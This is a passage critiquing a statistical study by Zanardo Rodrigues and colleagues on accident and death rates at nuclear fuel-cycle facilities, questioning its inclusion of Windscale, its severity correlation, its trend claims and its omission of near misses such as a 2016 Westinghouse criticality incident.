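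The accident rate is about 9 per 1,000 facility-years, with a 90% interval of 6 to 13. The death rate is much less certain. Of the 101 deaths, 88 came from the 1957 Windscale fire in Britain and from Soviet accidents, mainly the explosion at Kyshtym the same year. Zanardo Rodrigues and colleagues give a 90% interval of 20 to 35 deaths per 1,000 facility-years, but they calculate it almost as if deaths happened one at a time. Without the 33 deaths they attribute to Windscale, the rate would be 17.5, which is below the interval. The Windscale reactor made plutonium for weapons, so it is also doubtful whether the fire belongs in the sample.

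They argue that severity is roughly constant, because the numbers of accidents and deaths correlate at 0.996 across their groupings. Across the four types of facility alone, their figures give a correlation of only about 0.7. Reprocessing plants had 11 accidents and 53 deaths, while fuel fabrication plants had 12 accidents and 25 deaths.

The reported 99.9% fall in the death rate from the 1950s to the 2010s has a similar weakness, since it starts from the decade of the two disasters. The exposure figures are uncertain too. They exclude fully decommissioned plants, but those plants' accidents still count, which makes the rates too high.

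The database includes only events that killed someone or caused a confirmed radiation exposure above background. In 2016, about 100 kg of uranium-bearing material at a Westinghouse fuel plant in South Carolina exceeded the limits meant to prevent an accidental chain reaction. Zanardo Rodrigues and colleagues mention the incident as a warning, but under their rule it would count only if someone had received a confirmed dose. This baseline can show how often accidents have hurt people, but it omits the near misses that would give the earliest sign of a worse accident.
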